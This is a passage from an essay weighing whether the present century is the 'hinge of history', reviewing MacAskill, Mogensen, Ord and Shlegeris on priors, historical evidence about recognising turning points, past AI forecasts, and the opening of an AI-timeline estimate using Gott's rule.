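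Readers have raised this point with Karnofsky by asking him to call back in a few thousand years. He answers in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* that he tries to view history as an observer billions of years old would, for whom a few thousand years is a very short time. This perspective is a good reason not to treat the last two centuries as the natural state of the world, but it doesn't help predict whether the break will come in 2050 or in the year 5000. Karnofsky uses the past acceleration of growth and the prospects for AI to address that question.

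## How likely is it that we live at the most influential time?

Fast growth makes our time unusual, but people who live through it can still have little effect on what follows. The philosopher Derek Parfit believed our effect could be enormous. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he expected the next few centuries to be the most important in human history, and in *On What Matters* (2011) he wrote, "We live during the hinge of history." In a talk in Oxford in 2015 he added that there are probably no other intelligent beings in the observable universe. If so, only we can start a civilisation that spreads through the galaxy and lasts for billions of years, but we could also destroy ourselves before that happens.

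Parfit barely argued for this claim. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020), William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, described two views that might support it. On the *time of perils* view, named with a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan, we can destroy ourselves but have not yet learned how to prevent it. If we survive the next few centuries, we will be wiser or live on several planets, and the danger will pass. On the *value lock-in* view, which MacAskill associates with Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, some technology will soon let the people or machines that control it fix civilisation's values permanently. The most likely candidate is AI more capable than any human.

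MacAskill defines the influence of a time as the expected good that someone can do then by spending a unit of resources directly, rather than investing it. The *hinge of history hypothesis* is the claim that we live at the most influential time there will ever be.

Under this definition, influence depends on what people could do and what they know. Someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would become and could have talked him out of politics would have had great influence, even if they did nothing. A hunter-gatherer whose choices could have changed the whole future of our species, but who had no way of knowing this, had very little influence despite living at a pivotal time.

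MacAskill leaves out investment because he wants to help people who care about the distant future decide whether to give money away now or save it. At a real return of 5% a year, money grows 17,000-fold in 200 years. That delay is negligible if the future lasts for billions of years, so saving looks better unless we have exceptional opportunities now that later donors will not have.

### One chance in a hundred million

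MacAskill takes his prior from the self-sampling assumption, which the doomsday argument also uses. If you are a random draw from n people, the chance that you are among the m most influential is m/n. In the same way, a random Scot has 100 chances in 5.4 million of being among the hundred funniest people in Scotland. Suppose that a hundred trillion people are still to come. The chance that you are among the million most influential people ever is then

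1,000,000 / 100,000,000,000,000 = 1 in 100 million

MacAskill estimates that if people settle 0.1% of the stars in our galaxy, about a trillion trillion people are still to come, and the chance that we live at the most influential time falls to one in a million trillion. He accepts the self-indication assumption, which cancels the doomsday argument, but it doesn't raise this chance. Even if we are confident that a vast number of people will follow us, we still have to ask how our influence ranks among theirs.

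Raising the probability from 1 in 100 million to 10% would require a Bayes factor of about 10 million. A medical trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of about 3, and statisticians treat a factor of 100 as decisive. The arguments for the time of perils or for value lock-in are informal and concern events that have not happened yet. MacAskill could not see why they should count for much more than a good trial, let alone three million times more.

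Much of this huge number reflects how few living people could be among the most influential, rather than whether the present is special. About 8.3 billion people are alive today, so even if the million most influential people in history were all alive now, a randomly chosen living person would have only one chance in 8,300 of being among them. The chance that the most influential person in history is alive now is 8.3 billion in a hundred trillion, or about 1 in 12,000. Raising that to 10% takes a Bayes factor of about 1,300. MacAskill chose the more demanding claim because he was advising individuals, and a poor farmer gains no influence from living at an important time. The smaller factor is the relevant one for whether the *time* is special. Even this factor would be astronomical if a trillion trillion people were still to come.

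### Unlikely and fishy

A low prior would matter less if we could trust the evidence. MacAskill calls some claims "fishy" as well as unlikely, and they are suspicious for the same reason as the friend's report of drawing the prize ball. His example is a pack of cards. Any given order has a chance of about 1 in 10^68, but if the cards come out in perfect order, suit by suit, you suspect that nobody shuffled them. Even if you had put the chance of an unshuffled pack at only one in a million, the odds are now about 10^62 to 1 that the pack wasn't shuffled.

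If we seem to live at the hinge of history, the obvious alternative explanation is that we have reasoned badly. Present events are more vivid to us than past or future ones, and people who want the world to do more about extinction risk, MacAskill among them, have a motive to conclude that the risk is high. He would not have the same reason to suspect his reasoning if he had concluded that he lived in the 1,047th most influential century.

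*Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill, 2019) estimates how much the evidence should raise the probability that we are. MacAskill assumed that people living at the most influential time would certainly see evidence of it. He guessed that people in any other century would see equally strong evidence with a probability of 0.01, which would be right if this had happened in just one of the last hundred centuries. He thought this guess was generous to the hypothesis, since the founding of the great religions, the Reformation and the world wars might all have looked like the most influential time to people living then. The Bayes factor is then at most 100, which raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000.

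This calculation treats all impressive evidence as the same. The Reformation may have convinced people that they lived at the hinge, but they did not see machines doing scientific research or weapons that could destroy every large city. Perhaps far fewer than one in a hundred ordinary centuries would produce such evidence. MacAskill's number is a fair estimate for the feeling of living at the hinge, or for arguments that people could have made equally well in 1520.

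### What everyone already knows about our time

In 2019 MacAskill put the probability that ours is the most influential time at between 0.1% and 1%, though he called these figures made-up and unstable. He was willing to go above 1 in 1,000 because of general facts about the present, such as how early we live, how fast the economy is growing and that everyone lives on one planet.

A civilisation on one planet is small, so one person's resources make up a larger share of the total than they would in a civilisation spread across many planets. People can also contact almost anyone else immediately, whereas a message to the nearest star takes four years. A single disaster could also kill everyone. MacAskill thinks these facts should greatly raise our estimate of the chance that we live at the most influential time, but he doubts that our vulnerability to a single disaster matters much. An asteroid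 big enough to threaten us arrives about once in a hundred million years, and a hostile superintelligence, which Ord considers the largest risk this century, could pursue people to other planets. We may also stay close to Earth for tens of thousands of years, in which case many later generations will share our position.

MacAskill finds the argument from growth stronger. As Karnofsky's calculation showed, growth at today's pace cannot last ten thousand years. If the future depends on how people handle a few critical inventions, they are most likely to come across those inventions while technology is changing quickly. MacAskill reasons that anyone who sees at least a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth should see at least a 10% chance that it falls within the 10,000 years around us. Spread evenly over those hundred centuries, 10% gives this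 century a 0.1% chance, the lower end of his range.

Raising a prior of 0.1% to 10% takes a Bayes factor of about 110. A factor of 10 million is needed only if the prior ignores that growth is fast, that humanity lives on one planet and that only about 117 billion people have been born so far. People who believe that AI or engineered diseases make this century critical already know these facts, so their arguments about AI or disease do not need to supply the whole factor of 10 million.

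MacAskill can reply that these facts single out the next few thousand years rather than this century. But he agrees that a donor should compare this century with the times to which money can be sent, perhaps the next thousand years. If every century is equally likely to be the most influential of the next ten, ours starts with a probability of 10%. The astronomical numbers then no longer matter, and we have to compare this century with the few that follow it.

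### If this generation might be the last

In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2022) objects that MacAskill is no longer discussing Parfit's claim. Parfit thought our time decisive because our survival is in doubt. MacAskill's version of the hypothesis includes the assumption that an astronomical number of people will live. If we knew this, we would know that humanity survives, and nobody would need to worry about extinction this century.

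Mogensen suggests requiring only that the *expected* number of future people be astronomical, which is compatible with a serious risk of early extinction. The prior then looks quite different. Let N be the number of people now alive or still to come, in millions. If we knew N, the chance of being among the million most influential of them would be 1/N. Since we don't know it, we have to average 1/N over its possible values:

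P(you are among the million most influential) = sum over n of (1/n) × P(N = n) = E(1/N)

The prior should be calculated as E(1/N), where N is the population, rather than as 1/E(N). The two can differ greatly because small values of N dominate E(1/N) and large values dominate E(N). MacAskill did something like the second calculation in 2019, when he gave civilisation a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, derived an expected future of a million centuries, and took one in a million as his prior.

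Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation, which Mogensen puts at 7.7 billion people, is the last, and a 90% chance that a trillion trillion people will follow. Then

1/E(N) ≈ 1 in 900,000 trillion

E(1/N) ≈ 0.1 × 1/7,700 = 1 in 77,000

The second figure is thirteen orders of magnitude larger than MacAskill's prior of one in a million trillion, and about three orders of magnitude larger than his more cautious figure of 1 in 100 million.

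One in 77,000 still seems small, again because most living people are not among the top million. If this generation is the last, the most influential person among those alive now or yet to be born must already be alive. A 10% chance of being the last generation therefore implies at least a 10% chance that the most influential person from now on is already alive. This would give us little practical guidance if nobody could prevent extinction, since even the most influential person would have hardly any influence. But it shows that we cannot use a low prior for the hinge hypothesis to dismiss a high risk of extinction, because the prior depends on that risk.

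MacAskill had partly anticipated the problem. In March 2020 he added a note to his post saying that he meant the prior to be conditional on how long civilisation lasts, and that he was discussing the combined claim that this is the most influential century *and* that an enormous future lies ahead. That combined claim does have a tiny prior, but people who work to prevent extinction need only believe that the future might be enormous and that what we do now affects whether it happens.

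MacAskill also argues that, because at least 100 billion people have already lived, the chance of being among the million most influential people so far is at most 1 in 100,000. Mogensen replies that donors can't send money to the past, and that MacAskill himself believes we are more influential than anyone who came before us.

### Events that can happen only once

Ord objected to the prior itself in a comment under the 2019 post, arguing that early centuries deserve more weight than late ones because some of the events that would make a century decisive can happen only once. If humanity dies out or locks in its values in one century, it cannot do so in a later one.

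If the chance of such an event were known and the same in every century, the probability that it first happens in a given century would fall exponentially with time. We don't know the chance, so Ord suggests Laplace's *rule of succession*, which treats every value from zero to one as equally likely at first. After n periods without the event, the chance that it happens in the next one is

1/(n + 2)

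Ord slightly prefers another prior, which gives more weight to chances near zero or one and leads to 1/(2n + 2). *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the two formulas give this century a chance of about 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 4,000. But Ord thinks we should measure history in lives rather than years. He put the people alive today at about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived, which gives 5% or 2.5%. With the Population Reference Bureau's count and a further century of births at the present rate, the same method gives about 10% or 5%.

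As Ord points out, his approach is closely related to Gott's. It has the same weakness, which is that the answer depends on what we count and when we start. MacAskill asks why the count should begin with *Homo sapiens* rather than with the first mammals or the Industrial Revolution. If we count in years, the rule of succession gives a 55% chance of the event within the next century when we start with the first nuclear weapons in 1945, but 0.04% when we start 250,000 years ago.

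MacAskill also objects that the rule gives silly answers for other superlatives. The first human who ever lived would have had to assign a 50% chance to being the strongest human ever, even if they knew that billions more were coming. Nor do the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there will be exactly three people. The chances that the first, second or third is the most influential come to

1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4) = 3/4

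although one of them has to be. The missing quarter is the chance that the event has not happened by the end. This makes sense for a lock-in of values, which may never come, but not for a title that somebody must hold.

Ord replied that he would use the rule for events that prevent later ones, not for strength or beauty, and that he would adjust it by first estimating the period over which the event has an even chance of happening. His main, less precise point was that the prior should fall over time. He also thought MacAskill's prior was too strong, because it implied almost no chance of extinction or permanent lock-in in the next century, whatever the evidence. MacAskill came to agree that early people are more likely to be influential, but by less than Ord's formula implies, and in 2020 he called the proposal a red herring.

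Ord's prior is the chance that a decisive event happens this century, while MacAskill's is the chance that we live at the most influential time. The first is relevant to the second only if people can affect how the event turns out. In that case, a century that settles the whole future would be a natural candidate for the most influential one.

History does not clearly favour either prior. One commenter noted that a uniform prior would have made it very unlikely that life would reach the Moon within humanity's first million years. Another replied that a prior like Ord's would have made it unlikely to take so long, and added that first occurrences naturally cluster early, whereas the year something peaks may not come early.

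Anyone unsure which prior to use should average them, and the average will depend mostly on the larger one. If you give MacAskill's uniform prior of 1 in 100 million a weight of 90% and Ord's 5% a weight of 10%, the average is 0.5%. The probability stays astronomically low only if you are almost certain that the uniform prior is correct.

### Is it stranger to be early or to be influential?

Buck Shlegeris (2020), in *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history*, argues that if humanity has a vast future, living so near its beginning is more surprising than living at its most influential time. With a hundred trillion people to come, a random person has about a 1 in 850 chance of being among the first 117 billion. Given that we are that early, being alive in the most influential generation is a much smaller further coincidence, since about 7% of those 117 billion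 are alive now.

This helps only if early times are more likely to be influential than late ones, and Shlegeris gives reasons to think so. A small population on one planet can die out. Once people have settled distant parts of the universe, many of those places can never again affect one another, so no disaster can reach all of them. Civilisations may also tend to discover dangerous technologies before they discover reliable protection against them.

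If a civilisation has a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years and faces the same risk of extinction in every century, that risk must be about 0.00000009% per century. Shlegeris thinks we should instead start from today's dangers and work out how long humanity is likely to last, because we know more about those dangers than about the next trillion years. If nuclear weapons alone carry a risk of 0.1% per century, and no century is special, humanity will probably not last much more than a thousand centuries. At a risk of 10% per century, it would have only a 0.5% chance of surviving fifty centuries. A long future is therefore likely only if the risk falls, which would make the dangerous centuries unusual.

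MacAskill accepts that living early in history is important evidence. Part of the disagreement is about when to account for it. He starts with a tiny prior and then raises it because we are early, while Shlegeris and Ord include our early date in the prior from the beginning. Both methods must give the same answer if applied consistently. The smaller prior is misleading only when people compare it with the evidence about AI or disease without first raising it to account for our early date.

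Karnofsky concludes more broadly from our early date that every view of humanity's long-term future makes our time remarkable. It is plainly remarkable if people begin to settle the galaxy this century. Even if they begin 100,000 years from now and their civilisation lasts a billion years, more than 99.9% of its history still lies ahead of us. If they never do, a species will have come within reach of other planets after billions of years of life on Earth and somehow stopped there for good.

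Karnofsky's argument is a good answer to anyone who rejects a claim about the future merely because it would make the present remarkable. His last case is the weakest, because a species that dies out on its own planet may be ordinary, and we might be in the middle of its history. The argument also has little bearing on influence. The first humans lived even earlier than we do, in an even smaller population, but by MacAskill's definition they had very little influence because they could not have known how to use it.

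### Could we be in a simulation?

MacAskill's 2019 post includes a stranger explanation for why we might seem to live at the most influential time, which is that we may be in a simulation. Historians today study the Industrial Revolution far more than fourth-century Indonesia. If our descendants can simulate past societies in enough detail for the simulated people to be conscious, they will presumably simulate the most important period most often.

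Suppose a future civilisation runs a thousand simulations of the most influential century and one of each other century, all with as many people as the original. Someone who seems to live in an ordinary century is equally likely to be real or simulated, but for someone who seems to live in the most influential one, the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of a simulation. Evidence that we live in the most influential century would then mainly be evidence that we live in a simulation of it. MacAskill thinks this affects what we should do, because a simulation may end soon and preventing extinction inside it may achieve little.

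He was reluctant to rely on this argument and preferred the more ordinary explanation that the case for the hinge is weaker than it looks. That seems sensible, since nobody knows whether such simulations are possible or whether anyone would want to run them. Shlegeris thinks that this argument, too, gets most of its force from how early we live. If the future is vast and contains many simulations of early humans, nearly everyone who seems to be an early human is simulated, whether or not their century looks decisive.

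The simulation hypothesis is also an odd alternative for someone who finds the hinge hypothesis too extraordinary, because it requires that humanity, or some other civilisation, survived and became immensely powerful, and that there was a real hinge for it to study. The practical stakes would also remain high. Even if the odds were 1,000 to 1 that we are simulated, someone who could protect a hundred trillion future lives if they were real would still have an expected 100 billion lives at stake, many more than the number of people alive now.

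### Has influence been rising?

MacAskill's second argument does not depend on the prior. He thinks that influence has increased through history, mainly because knowledge has, and that we should expect this to continue. An educated European in 1600 believed in werewolves and in witches who could summon storms, and regarded slavery and torture as normal. They could not have known how long humanity might last or how to help it survive. If they wanted to benefit the distant future, we should prefer that they had saved their money and left it to us.

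The comparison with 1970 is closer, but MacAskill thinks we are still better placed to use the money well than people were then. Scientists worked out the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and philosophers began to study the ethics of creating future people seriously only after *Reasons and Persons*. People in later centuries will presumably find similar gaps in our understanding, so we should leave the money to them.

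Shlegeris agrees that influence has probably been rising and may peak after the present decade, but he doubts it can rise for long. If influence comes from the ability to prevent extinction, it has to fall once humanity is safe, and if humanity never becomes safe, there will be no long future to influence. MacAskill also expects the growth of knowledge to slow eventually, at which point donors should start to spend. The upward trend therefore supports waiting for a while, but we can't tell from it whether influence will peak in twenty years or two thousand.

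If we can multiply our money 17,000-fold by saving it, we have an opportunity that very few people in a long history could have, because returns like that cannot continue forever. As Shlegeris observes, a person who thinks we are too ordinary to have exceptional influence should also doubt that we can have it through our savings. MacAskill's definition avoids this contradiction only because it doesn't count investment as influence.

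Mogensen finds that definition unclear in several places. MacAskill says that we should use *our* probabilities to calculate the good that past people could have done, but then treats their ignorance as a reason why they had less influence. He measures what they *could* have done, yet also counts their mistaken moral beliefs as limiting their influence, although such beliefs affect only what they would have chosen. Mogensen suggests asking what past people would have done if they had tried to do the most good by their own lights, and then judging the results by ours.

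He sees no easy way to fix the distinction between spending and investing. MacAskill counts time spent on increasing the number of altruists as investment, but seems to count founding a religion that shapes people's values for centuries as direct spending. We could define investment as using resources to do good in the distant future, but then everything that people like MacAskill want to do for the distant future would be investment, and they would have no choice to make between the two.

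Even with a clear distinction, a rising trend might not favour saving. Suppose that a unit of resources did 1 unit of good in 1600 whether someone spent it or invested it, and that it does 100 units today either way. The good done by spending has risen a hundredfold, but we still have no reason to prefer saving. The decision depends on the difference between the two options, and MacAskill's history covers only one of them.

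In *When and What Is the "Hinge of History"?*, Roussos, Adler and colleagues (2025) tested six existing definitions of the hinge and one of their own. They asked whether each definition gave human choices a central place, helped with decisions and had implications for the use of resources. None fully met all three criteria. They conclude that strong action against particular risks can be justified without showing that the present is the most critical moment in history. This seems right for most purposes. A government deciding whether to regulate dangerous research on viruses needs to know the risk and the cost of reducing it. It doesn't need to know how this century compares with later ones, unless it could realistically wait for a better moment to act.

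### MacAskill changes his mind

MacAskill has since moved a long way from his 2020 position. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he contrasted the "outside view", which predicts the future from long-run trends and the improbability of living at a crucial time, with the "inside view", which tries to understand the mechanisms at work. He had informally compared the two views' predictions for several years and concluded that one group of people who took the inside view had repeatedly been right. They had recognised early in 2020 that exponential growth in coronavirus cases would change the world, and they had also made better predictions about vaccines, solar power and progress in AI.

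If he is right, the hinge hypothesis becomes less fishy, because it is less likely to result from bad reasoning. But this support is modest. MacAskill wished he had kept a formal record, and he acknowledged that expert forecasters with strong track records do not share many of his views. Predicting a pandemic a few weeks ahead is also much easier than judging which century will matter most.

His other reason was the evidence about AI, which he thought had become far stronger since 2017 because AI systems were now doing well on tests of machine-learning research. He also argued that the next five to ten years are "a special time", because investment in AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. Evidence of this kind is better than a general sense that the present is important, since most centuries would not have produced it. *Preparing for the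 Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) considers what would follow if AI squeezed a century of technological progress into a decade.

MacAskill now works at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In its paper *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he argues that events fairly likely to happen within our lifetimes could shape civilisation for as long as it lasts. For example, a dominant power could train an AI to enforce a constitution, store copies of it in many places, and use the original to check whether later AIs had drifted from their purpose. If rulers never died and could design the next generation's values, two of the main reasons societies have always changed would disappear.

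He also rejects an inference that resembles his own inductive argument, that history will stay in flux because it always has been. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. According to his Forethought page, he published papers in March 2026 on two related subjects, practical projects to prepare for human-level AI and the character that AI systems should have.

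In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of uncertainty about how well things will go, to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. That leaves two thirds for all later centuries combined, so at most two of them can be expected to reduce the variance as much as this one. On this estimate, ours is one of the three most decisive centuries from now on, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier estimates of a 0.1% to 1% probability that it is the most influential.

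The two estimates measure slightly different things. Events in a century can determine much of the future without anyone having much influence in MacAskill's sense, if the people alive at the time can't tell which of their actions would improve the outcome.

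## Can people tell when they are living through a turning point?

DeBoer and MacAskill both suspect that people tend to overrate the importance of their own time. Anyone who thinks our time is exceptional has to assume that people can recognise a turning point while living through it. Historians and psychologists have tested parts of both ideas.

### The chronicler who knows everything but the future

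The philosopher Arthur Danto argued in the 1960s that nobody can know the full significance of an event when it happens. He imagined an ideal chronicler who instantly knows and records everything that happens, even in other people's minds. In 1618 this chronicler would record that Protestant nobles had thrown two Catholic governors out of a window in Prague. But the chronicler could not write that the Thirty Years War had begun, because nobody yet knew how long the war would last. Danto called such statements *narrative sentences*. *Danto's Dialectic* quotes a definition of them as sentences that refer to at least two events at different times but describe only the earliest. "We are living through a turning point" is a similar statement, since its truth depends on what happens later.

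*What did Danto show?* separates two obstacles facing the chronicler. Sometimes the outcome is still open. When a group of animals splits off from its population, for example, biologists can't tell for many generations whether a new species has begun. At other times the evidence is already there, but people lack the concept they need to understand it. In 1831 Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours searching the rocks of a Welsh valley for fossils, and neither noticed the scratches and boulders a glacier had left all around them. Darwin later wrote that these signs were no less plain than the remains of a burnt-down house.

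Neither obstacle prevents people from making a good guess. A doctor can't know whether a patient will survive, but can still give useful odds. Danto's argument also applies to sceptics, because whether this century is ordinary depends on later events too. How well people guess has to be tested against evidence.

### Two million diplomatic cables

Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting history*, studied nearly two million cables that the US State Department and its embassies exchanged between 1973 and 1979. Most dealt with routine matters such as officials' travel plans. The researchers estimated how important a cable had seemed at the time by scoring 22 of its labels, including how secret it was and whether it needed the attention of the president or the secretary of state. They measured its importance in hindsight by whether the department's historians had included it, decades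 later, in the official record of American foreign policy. The historians chose 1,723 cables, fewer than one in a thousand.

The scores contained real information. Eight of the ten highest-scoring cables concerned the most important events of the period, such as the Iranian Revolution and Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia. But a test on the cables from 1979, with the cut-off that best balanced the two kinds of error, gave these results:

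| | Historians chose it | Historians did not choose it |
|---|---|---|
| High score at the time | 17 | 753 |
| Low score at the time | 151 | 320,733 |

About 98% of the high-scoring cables were false alarms, and 90% of the cables that historians later chose had low scores. A high score was still strong evidence, with a Bayes factor of about 43, because about 10% of the chosen cables had high scores, compared with 0.23% of the others. It raised a cable's chance of being chosen from about 1 in 1,900 to 1 in 45, while a low score reduced the odds by only 10%. Most alarms were false because historic cables are so rare, just as ball 7 probably came from a large urn when the warehouse held a thousand large urns for every small one. So even if nearly all past announcements of a turning point were wrong, the next one could still be good evidence.

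Risi and colleagues also built a machine-learning model to imitate Danto's chronicler, using the cables' text as well as their labels. They trained it on earlier cables to predict which ones historians tend to choose, and it then picked 200 from 1979. The historians had chosen 27 of these, and another 83 concerned the same subjects as those 27. The model missed 141 cables that the historians had chosen. Among all the historians' choices, it gave one of the lowest scores to a cable from a review of the department's policy against hiring gay people. Nobody had classified that cable as secret, and scholars recognised its place in the history of gay rights only later.

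Risi and colleagues conclude that Danto was substantively correct. But their figures probably exaggerate how badly the diplomats did, because historians publish only a few of the many cables about any important event. A diplomat who marked a cable secret and urgent was not necessarily predicting that historians would value it, either. Cables from seven years can show whether people recognise important events, but not whether they can tell an important century from an ordinary one.

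### False alarms

The clearest false alarms are predictions that give a date for the end of the world. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. The broadcaster Harold Camping announced the Day of Judgement for 21 May 2011 and the destruction of the world for 21 October. These failures discredit the biblical calculations behind them, but they are weaker evidence against warnings in general. Anyone who checks past predictions of human extinction will find that they all failed, however good the reasoning was, because nobody would have survived a correct one.

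Predictions of lesser disasters are a fairer test, and some have come true. Alexander gives the Second World War as an example on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) finds that predictions of technology destroying civilisation are similar enough to suggest a common social pattern, but accepts that the reasoning behind each one must be judged separately.

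Some claims to be living through a turning point are hard to classify even in hindsight. In the third century BC, Li Si, an adviser to the king of Qin, urged the king to conquer the rival Chinese states at once, calling it "the one moment in ten thousand ages". MacAskill cites this as an example of people overrating what is happening around them. But Qin defeated the last of its rivals in 221 BC, and its king became the first emperor of China. His dynasty fell about fifteen years later, but emperors ruled China for most of the next two thousand years. Li Si exaggerated, and he had a motive, since he wanted the king to act, but he was right that unification was within reach and would matter enormously. Similarly, people who call our century the most important ever could be wrong about its rank but right that a major change is happening.

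Sceptics about AI often point to early forecasts of machines as intelligent as people. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that such machines would arrive and transform science in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for a machine of superhuman intelligence to about 1994. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed 95 dated forecasts of human-level AI, the earliest from the 1950s. They found little support for the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, since only 12 of the 55 forecasts they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. They found more support for the joke that AI is always about twenty years away. Of the forecasts, 34 put it 16 to 25 years away, and the 15 whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern.

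Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' forecasts looked the same as everyone else's, but that finding came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the column they had used to identify experts recorded whether a forecast relied on expert authority. As a result, several people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong sorted the forecasts again. Of the forecasts from researchers working on general AI, 54% fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers, although the data were very sparse.

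Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, estimated by eye that the median forecast of when AI will arrive had moved about a year later every year. If people always say AI is twenty years away, their forecasts are very weak evidence of when it will arrive. They aren't evidence that it is further away either, because someone who repeats the same forecast every year will be wrong many times before being right once.

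The best-known forecasts are also a poor sample of what researchers believed. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced many of them to their sources. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article was carelessly written, giving Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald". In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected human-level machines within twenty years, while another 42% correctly expected them to take more than fifty. The field had learned from its early failures, and Muehlhauser found that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect after about 1973.

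### A revolution that economists ruled out

People also miss real turning points. In *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, the historian E. A. Wrigley points out that an ordinary English person in the 1790s would certainly have known about the revolution in France, but would have been astonished to learn that the changes at home were also a revolution, and that later generations would think it far more important.

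The leading economists did no better. According to Wrigley, Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo all dismissed the possibility of what we now call the industrial revolution, and they had a good reason. The supply of land was fixed, and land provided wool, timber and the charcoal for smelting iron as well as food. A growing economy would have to use worse land, or work the same land harder, until returns fell and growth stopped. All past experience seemed to support them. (Some historians of economics think they regarded the end of growth as too distant to matter much.)

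Coal broke the pattern by letting people use energy that plants had stored over millions of years. According to Wrigley's article for VoxEU, coal already supplied half of the energy used in England and Wales in the first decade of the eighteenth century, and 79% a hundred years later. Yet in 1817 Ricardo wrote that the economy's eventual stagnation would be "rendered permanent by the laws of nature". Like Darwin in Wales, he had the evidence around him but lacked the idea that would have made sense of it. People didn't fully understand what had happened until Karl Marx's generation.

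Sudden turning points may be easier to recognise. Within days of the storming of the Bastille, people in France saw it as a legitimate act of popular revolution. English industry grew too gradually to have a day like that. Confident public opinion is therefore better evidence about a political upheaval than about a slow change in how people produce things.

Alexander adds that people worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol until both had done great harm. He argues that nobody can fairly use old false alarms to dismiss a new warning without showing that false alarms are more common than ignored dangers, which he doubts anyone has done. Even showing that would not be enough, because false alarms outnumbered misses five to one among the 1979 cables, and a high score still multiplied the odds by 43. The strength of a warning as evidence depends on how often people raise the alarm at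 real turning points compared with ordinary times.

### Do people overrate the present?

Matthew Connelly, a historian who worked on the cables, refers in Scientific American to "a kind of narcissism of the present". Few psychological studies seem to have measured this directly, so most of the evidence comes from research on related biases.

*Why do we overestimate the importance of the country we live in?* (Warren, 2020) describes a study in which people in 35 countries estimated what share of world history their own country was responsible for. The average answer was 11% in Switzerland, 55% in Britain and 61% in Russia. The British and Russian averages add up to 116%, so at least one of those groups must have overestimated its country's share. A similar test of whether people overrate their own era would need answers from people in many different centuries.

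Studies of how people judge public events have found a bias towards the years of their youth rather than the present. *The connotation of "old"* recounts that when Schuman and Scott asked people which national or world events of the previous fifty years seemed especially important, respondents tended to choose events from their own adolescence and early adulthood. The New Republic reports that the Danish psychologists Jonathan Koppel and Dorthe Berntsen investigated the same tendency. It would lead a twenty-year-old today to overrate the 2020s and a sixty-year-old to overrate the 1980s.

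Ease of recall may be part of the explanation. In *Memory accessibility as a cue for perceived importance*, participants studied 20 scientific theories and later tried to recall their names. They rated the theories they could recall as more important, even after the researchers controlled for prior familiarity. If the same is true of historical events, recent ones will seem more important than they are, as MacAskill suspected.

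Another bias might make people expect too little change. Bellemare (2013) quotes the summary of a study by Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson, which found that people of all ages believed they had changed a lot in the past but would change little in the future. Bellemare sees this as support for chronocentrism. But if people think about history in the same way, they will underestimate the changes still to come, whereas critics of AI forecasts usually accuse forecasters of overestimating them.

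### What a biased witness is worth

Even if people greatly overrate the importance of their own time, that doesn't show their time is ordinary. The table shows how much an announcement of a turning point should change a 10% prior probability that one is happening, depending on how often people make such announcements.

| Chance of an announcement at a real turning point | Chance of an announcement in an ordinary period | Bayes factor | Posterior probability |
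|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 92% |
| 100% | 10% | 10 | 53% |
| 50% | 25% | 2 | 18% |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 10% |
| 20% | 50% | 0.4 | 4% |

The first row uses MacAskill's 2019 guess that one ordinary century in a hundred would look like the hinge of history. More false alarms or more misses reduce the Bayes factor, but it falls below one only if people announce turning points less often during real ones than at other times, as in the last row. That could happen if real changes were usually too slow or strange to notice while lesser events attracted all the attention. England in the 1790s may have been such a case, but one example is not enough to establish a rule.

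The same reasoning applies when you discover that a particular person is biased. Suppose you start at 10%, and a friend's confident claim that AI will transform the world raises your estimate to 53%. You then learn that your friend has invested heavily in AI and would have made the claim whether or not it was true. Your estimate should return to 10%. This drop only removes the weight you gave to your friend's word, though it may feel like evidence against the claim. If you went down to 4%, you would be treating your friend's uninformative claim as evidence that AI won't transform the world.

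It is also easy to propose a bias in the other direction. Alexander observes that people may avoid thinking about problems that are frightening or expensive to fix. Pointing out that believers have a motive to exaggerate doesn't settle which bias is stronger.

When people who are biased toward a claim search hard for support and find little, their failure is evidence against the claim. If advocates have spent years looking for signs of a turning point and can offer only arguments that would have sounded just as good a century ago, we should think a turning point less likely, because they would probably have found better evidence of a real one.

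## How should the principle affect forecasts of transformative AI?

Bayes's theorem requires a prior as well as evidence, and the simplest prior for AI is based on how long people have been trying to build it. The field began at a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956, and one of its central aims ever since has been *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), programs that can do virtually any intellectual task as well as a person. *Transformative AI*, by contrast, is AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. AGI is the easier place to begin because the search for it has a starting date.

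### Seventy years of trying

Treat the search for AGI as a thing with a lifespan, which began in 1956 and will end when somebody succeeds. It is now 70 years old. By Gott's rule, the chance that it ends within the next x years is

x/(x + 70)

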